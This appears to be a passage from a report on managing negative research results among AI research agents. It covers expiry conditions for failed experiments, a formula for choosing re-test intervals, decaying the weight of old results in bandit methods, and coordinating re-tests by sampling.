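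| Field | Possible entry for this result |
|---|---|
| Failed step | One run with the new coefficients ended at a loss of 3.28895, against 3.28684 with the standard ones |
| Conditions | Six repetitions of the step, 16-bit arithmetic, the recipe at that time |
| Reason | Unknown |
| Reopen if | Any of the listed conditions changes |

Since the reason is unknown, the last field is partly guesswork. The recipe contains dozens of settings, and reopening the result whenever one changed would be wasteful. The difference in loss is also small enough that it could be partly luck if the runs used different seeds. An organisation could give a record like this both an expiry event and an expiry date, so that the result still expires if the list missed a relevant change.

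Agents also need to be able to tell when a record has expired. Ding and colleagues warn that an old memory can override a new observation because nothing marks the memory as out of date. Summaries can make this worse. A summary of 50 failures might keep the warning but drop the conditions under which they happened, so nobody could tell which events should reopen the record.

### How long to wait before a re-test

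An organisation that sets expiry dates for negative results can estimate a sensible interval *T*, in years, between re-tests. The estimate uses the cost *c* of a re-test, the yearly chance *h* that a rejected direction becomes workable, and the yearly loss *b* from missing the direction after that happens.

Re-tests cost *c*/*T* a year. A revival happens on average halfway between two re-tests, so the organisation misses it for *T*/2 years. The average yearly cost is therefore

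c/T + hbT/2

A longer interval reduces the cost of re-tests but increases the loss from delay. The total is lowest where its rate of change, −c/T² + hb/2, equals zero, which gives

T = √(2c/(hb))

If a re-test costs $3,000, the yearly loss is $100,000 and the chance of revival is 10%, the best interval between re-tests is about nine months. The average cost is about $7,700 a year, half for re-tests and half from delay. The table gives the best interval for other losses and chances of revival, at the same cost per re-test.

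| Yearly loss from missing a revival | Interval if the chance is 10% a year | Interval if the chance is 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 3 months | 9 months |
| $100,000 | 9 months | 2.4 years |
| $10,000 | 2.4 years | 7.7 years |

These inputs are hard to estimate, but the square root makes the result fairly tolerant of errors. An organisation that underestimates the yearly loss by a factor of four will wait twice as long as it should, which raises its average cost by only 25%. If a missed revival costs $100,000 a year, the confidence interval of 1.6% to 11.3% in the audit above gives a re-test interval of nine months to two years.

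The formula assumes that *h* is small, so a revival between any two re-tests is unlikely. It also assumes that re-tests are perfect. If each has 60% power and its misses are independent, the organisation may need several attempts to notice a revival, so the best interval falls to about six months and the average cost rises to about $11,800 a year. But if a shared flaw causes the misses, testing more often just repeats the same error.

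The formula also assumes that revivals are equally likely at any time. Many will follow the release of a new base model or tool, and an organisation that knows this should re-test soon after the release instead of waiting for a scheduled date. The formula is more useful for changes that the organisation cannot predict.

Bandit methods such as Thompson sampling can deal with change by giving old results less weight. In the earlier example, ten failures in a row left a 0.05% chance of another trial, however long ago they happened. The tutorial by Russo and colleagues includes a version in which estimates gradually return to the agent's starting belief. If the ten failures lose half their weight each year, the chance rises to 1.6% after one year, 9% after two and 21% after three.

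Reducing the weight of negative results as they age does not require a separate expiry date for each direction. However, someone still has to choose the rate, and a single rate would discount a proof as quickly as a crashed run. An organisation could set a slower rate for results whose causes it understands and that do not depend on current tools.

### Avoiding a rush of repeated tests

Supporters of shared negative results could object that expiry brings back the duplicated work that sharing was meant to end. The cost can be large. An organisation that re-tested 1,000 rejected directions every nine months, at $3,000 each, would spend about $3.9 million a year on roughly 1,300 re-tests. Reopening every direction after each new base model could cost even more.

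When a negative result expires, one team can repeat the test and the others can read the outcome in a shared record. This requires some coordination, because if the expired result is deleted, hundreds of agents could start the same test on the same day. The result should instead stay in the record, marked as untested under current conditions, and a queue should assign the re-test to one agent.

The organisation can also re-test a sample before reopening everything. Suppose a new base model puts 1,000 verdicts in doubt. If the organisation re-tests 60 chosen at random and finds no reversals, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the 1,000 have expired, provided the re-tests always detect an expired verdict. This would cost $180,000, compared with $3 million to re-test all 1,000. If each re-test had only a 60% chance of detecting an expired verdict, the organisation would need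 about 100 re-tests for the same confidence.

Even so, 5% of 1,000 directions is 50, and some of those could be valuable. Before sampling, the organisation should find the verdicts whose records list a condition that the new model has changed, and test the most valuable of those first.

For the rest, the money could go to new ideas instead. In the earlier example, a rejected idea had a 4.5% chance of working and a new one had a 10% chance. If rejected ideas revive at 10% a year, they become as likely to work as new ones after about seven months. At 1% a year, this takes almost six years. An organisation that does not know its own rate could therefore easily re-test far too often, or almost never.
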